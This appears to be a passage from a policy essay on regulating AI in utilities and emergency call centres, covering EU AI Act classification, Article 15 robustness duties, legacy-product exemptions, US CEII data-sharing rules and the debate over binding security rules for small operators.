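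The emergency examples are stricter about AI that only advises. AI that sorts waiting calls is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A transcription tool is not high-risk, although a wrong house number in a transcript can send an ambulance to the wrong street.

These answers may change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on May 19, before the EU adopted the new definition. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

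### Article 15 and self-assessment

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose throughout its life. Backup or fail-safe plans can provide some of this robustness. The supplier has to address corrupted training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but text planted to mislead a system is an input designed to cause mistakes.

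A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only those that the manufacturer's declaration under that act covers. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates wouldn't be enough for a model that an attacker can poison. Because the rule applies only to cybersecurity, the supplier still has to show that the model is accurate.

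Suppliers of utility safety components and emergency-call AI normally assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act. Among the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, currently need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate a product after it goes on sale. The EU's AI Office takes over that role when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, except for utility safety components, which national authorities still oversee.

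A supplier that builds on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company covering the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a utility turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, it takes on the supplier's duties, and the original supplier must provide documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original supplier can avoid having to provide these by stating clearly that nobody may convert its product into a high-risk system.

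The incident reporting rules also have a gap. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a disruption to critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to count as a serious incident. If AI caused a four-day shutdown like the one at the British power plant, the shutdown might not qualify unless it also harmed people, property or the environment.

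### Old products after December 2, 2027

The European Union postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts start on August 2, 2028.

Even then, the rules will not cover everything in use. A system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later units of the same model. If a supplier sells its first chlorine detector in November 2027, it can sell identical ones to private water companies in 2035 without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, which should include the AI in most public emergency centers.

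A detector sold in 2035 could run for 20 years, so unassessed AI could still be in service in 2055. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to improve a design. The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

### Public and national registers

Suppliers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them. Safety components in utilities go in national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* and *Article 49*.

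The preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reserves the secure, non-public part of the EU database for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. For utilities, it specifies only that registration is at national level, so their entries are not necessarily secret, and public access may differ from country to country.

Emergency-call AI goes into the EU database, and a public authority that uses it must register its use. Attackers can then see which product a center relies on, but residents and researchers can also ask how that product performs. The keyword lists and score thresholds can stay out of the database.

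### Sharing grid data under CEII rules

Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) is a US legal category for information that is too sensitive to publish but that outsiders sometimes need. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) manages most of it. CEII includes detailed engineering and design information that would help someone plan an attack on the energy system, but not a facility's location alone.

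The detailed network models that utilities file with FERC are one example of critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII). A power engineer could use them to calculate *H*, the table used in false-data attacks on the grid, or to find out which lines a new data center would overload. Federal law lets FERC refuse ordinary public-records requests for CEII, but people with a legitimate need can request access by identifying themselves, explaining the need and signing a confidentiality agreement. A CEII designation lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it, much like the expiring exceptions that GDS recommends for closed code.

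Sharing critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) with approved users under an agreement supports independent research without putting the data online, but an attacker could steal any user's copy. An engineer who uploads CEII to a public chatbot has probably broken the agreement. CEII protection applies to information held by the federal government, so it doesn't stop a utility from revealing the same details in a purchase notice.

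The CEII designation can also hide poor performance. Since September 2020, FERC and NERC have kept filings about individual CIP violations confidential. Naming a utility with an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker, but customers and researchers now have much less information about whether the audits work.

### Who checks a small utility

| | Large US grid operator | Small US water utility | County ECC |
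|---|---|---|---|
| Main security rules | NERC CIP | A federal duty to assess risks and plan for emergencies, if it serves more than 3,300 people | FBI rules, if it uses criminal records |
| Outside check | Full audit at least every three years | The utility certifies to the EPA every five years that it has done the work | An audit every three years of how it protects those records |
| Who tests its AI | The operator and its supplier | Usually the supplier | Usually the supplier |
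| Staff for compliance | A department | Perhaps one operator, part-time | Perhaps a county IT employee |

Most US community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, so even the five-yearly duty doesn't apply to them. State inspectors visit to check water quality, and in March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in those visits. Three states sued, two water associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the requirement that October.

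An auditor at the county emergency communications center might check who can look up a criminal record but not whether the AI ranks strokes below minor crashes. Federal reliability rules for 911 apply mainly to the companies that carry the calls. The county pays for the AI system and may be the only body that reviews it.

European rules leave similar gaps. NIS2 generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, and the UK's threshold of 200,000 people served excludes the smallest water companies. The AI Act has no size threshold, so it would cover a high-risk detector at a plant with eight operators, but the plant would mostly depend on the supplier's own assessment.

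### The dispute over binding rules

The best evidence for binding rules comes from cases where checks are weak. In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply with requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some still used factory passwords. The EPA probably didn't choose the systems at random, and a violation may be only a missing section in a plan, but using a factory password is a serious weakness.

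In a separate review in November 2024, the EPA's inspector general scanned 1,062 drinking water systems from the outside and found critical or high-risk flaws at 97 of them (9%), which served about 27 million people. The scan covered mostly large systems, so it doesn't show how small ones compare. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach any pumps through the flaws.

There is some evidence that regulation reduces harm. In the 2025 SANS survey, regulated sites reported about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites tend to be larger and better funded, however, so regulation may not be the cause.

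A water utility that saves money on security passes part of the risk to its customers, who can't switch suppliers. ARI considers existing US federal frameworks poorly suited to AI threats such as corrupted training data, and wants Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines.

The opposing argument is that compliance takes time from the few people who could improve security. NERC's patching rule requires a utility to review each of its sources of patches about ten times a year. With 40 sources and half an hour per review, that takes about 200 hours a year before the utility installs anything. A grid company has the staff for that, but at a town waterworks those hours might be better spent changing passwords and practicing manual operation.

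The European Union partly conceded this point when it amended the AI Act. It acknowledged that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, though it blamed late standards and slow authorities more than the Act's requirements. It also let somewhat larger suppliers use the simpler technical documents already allowed for small and medium-sized ones.

Much of the burden of checking these systems comes from every operator repeating the same work. Suppose fifty water companies buy the same detector and each spends 80 hours assessing it, or 4,000 hours in total. If one independent assessor instead spent 400 hours on the product and shared the report, each company might need only 16 hours to check its own installation. That would take 1,200 hours in total, and the shared assessment could be far more thorough than any single company's.

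This favors binding rules on suppliers, with a short list of duties for small operators. The list would still have to cover the passwords, network connections and fallback at each site, because the supplier's assessor can't check those from a laboratory. Site visits would also need funding. A state inspector who already comes to test the water could ask to see the PLC's password settings and a record of the last manual run, but would need training and the legal authority that the EPA failed to secure in 2023.
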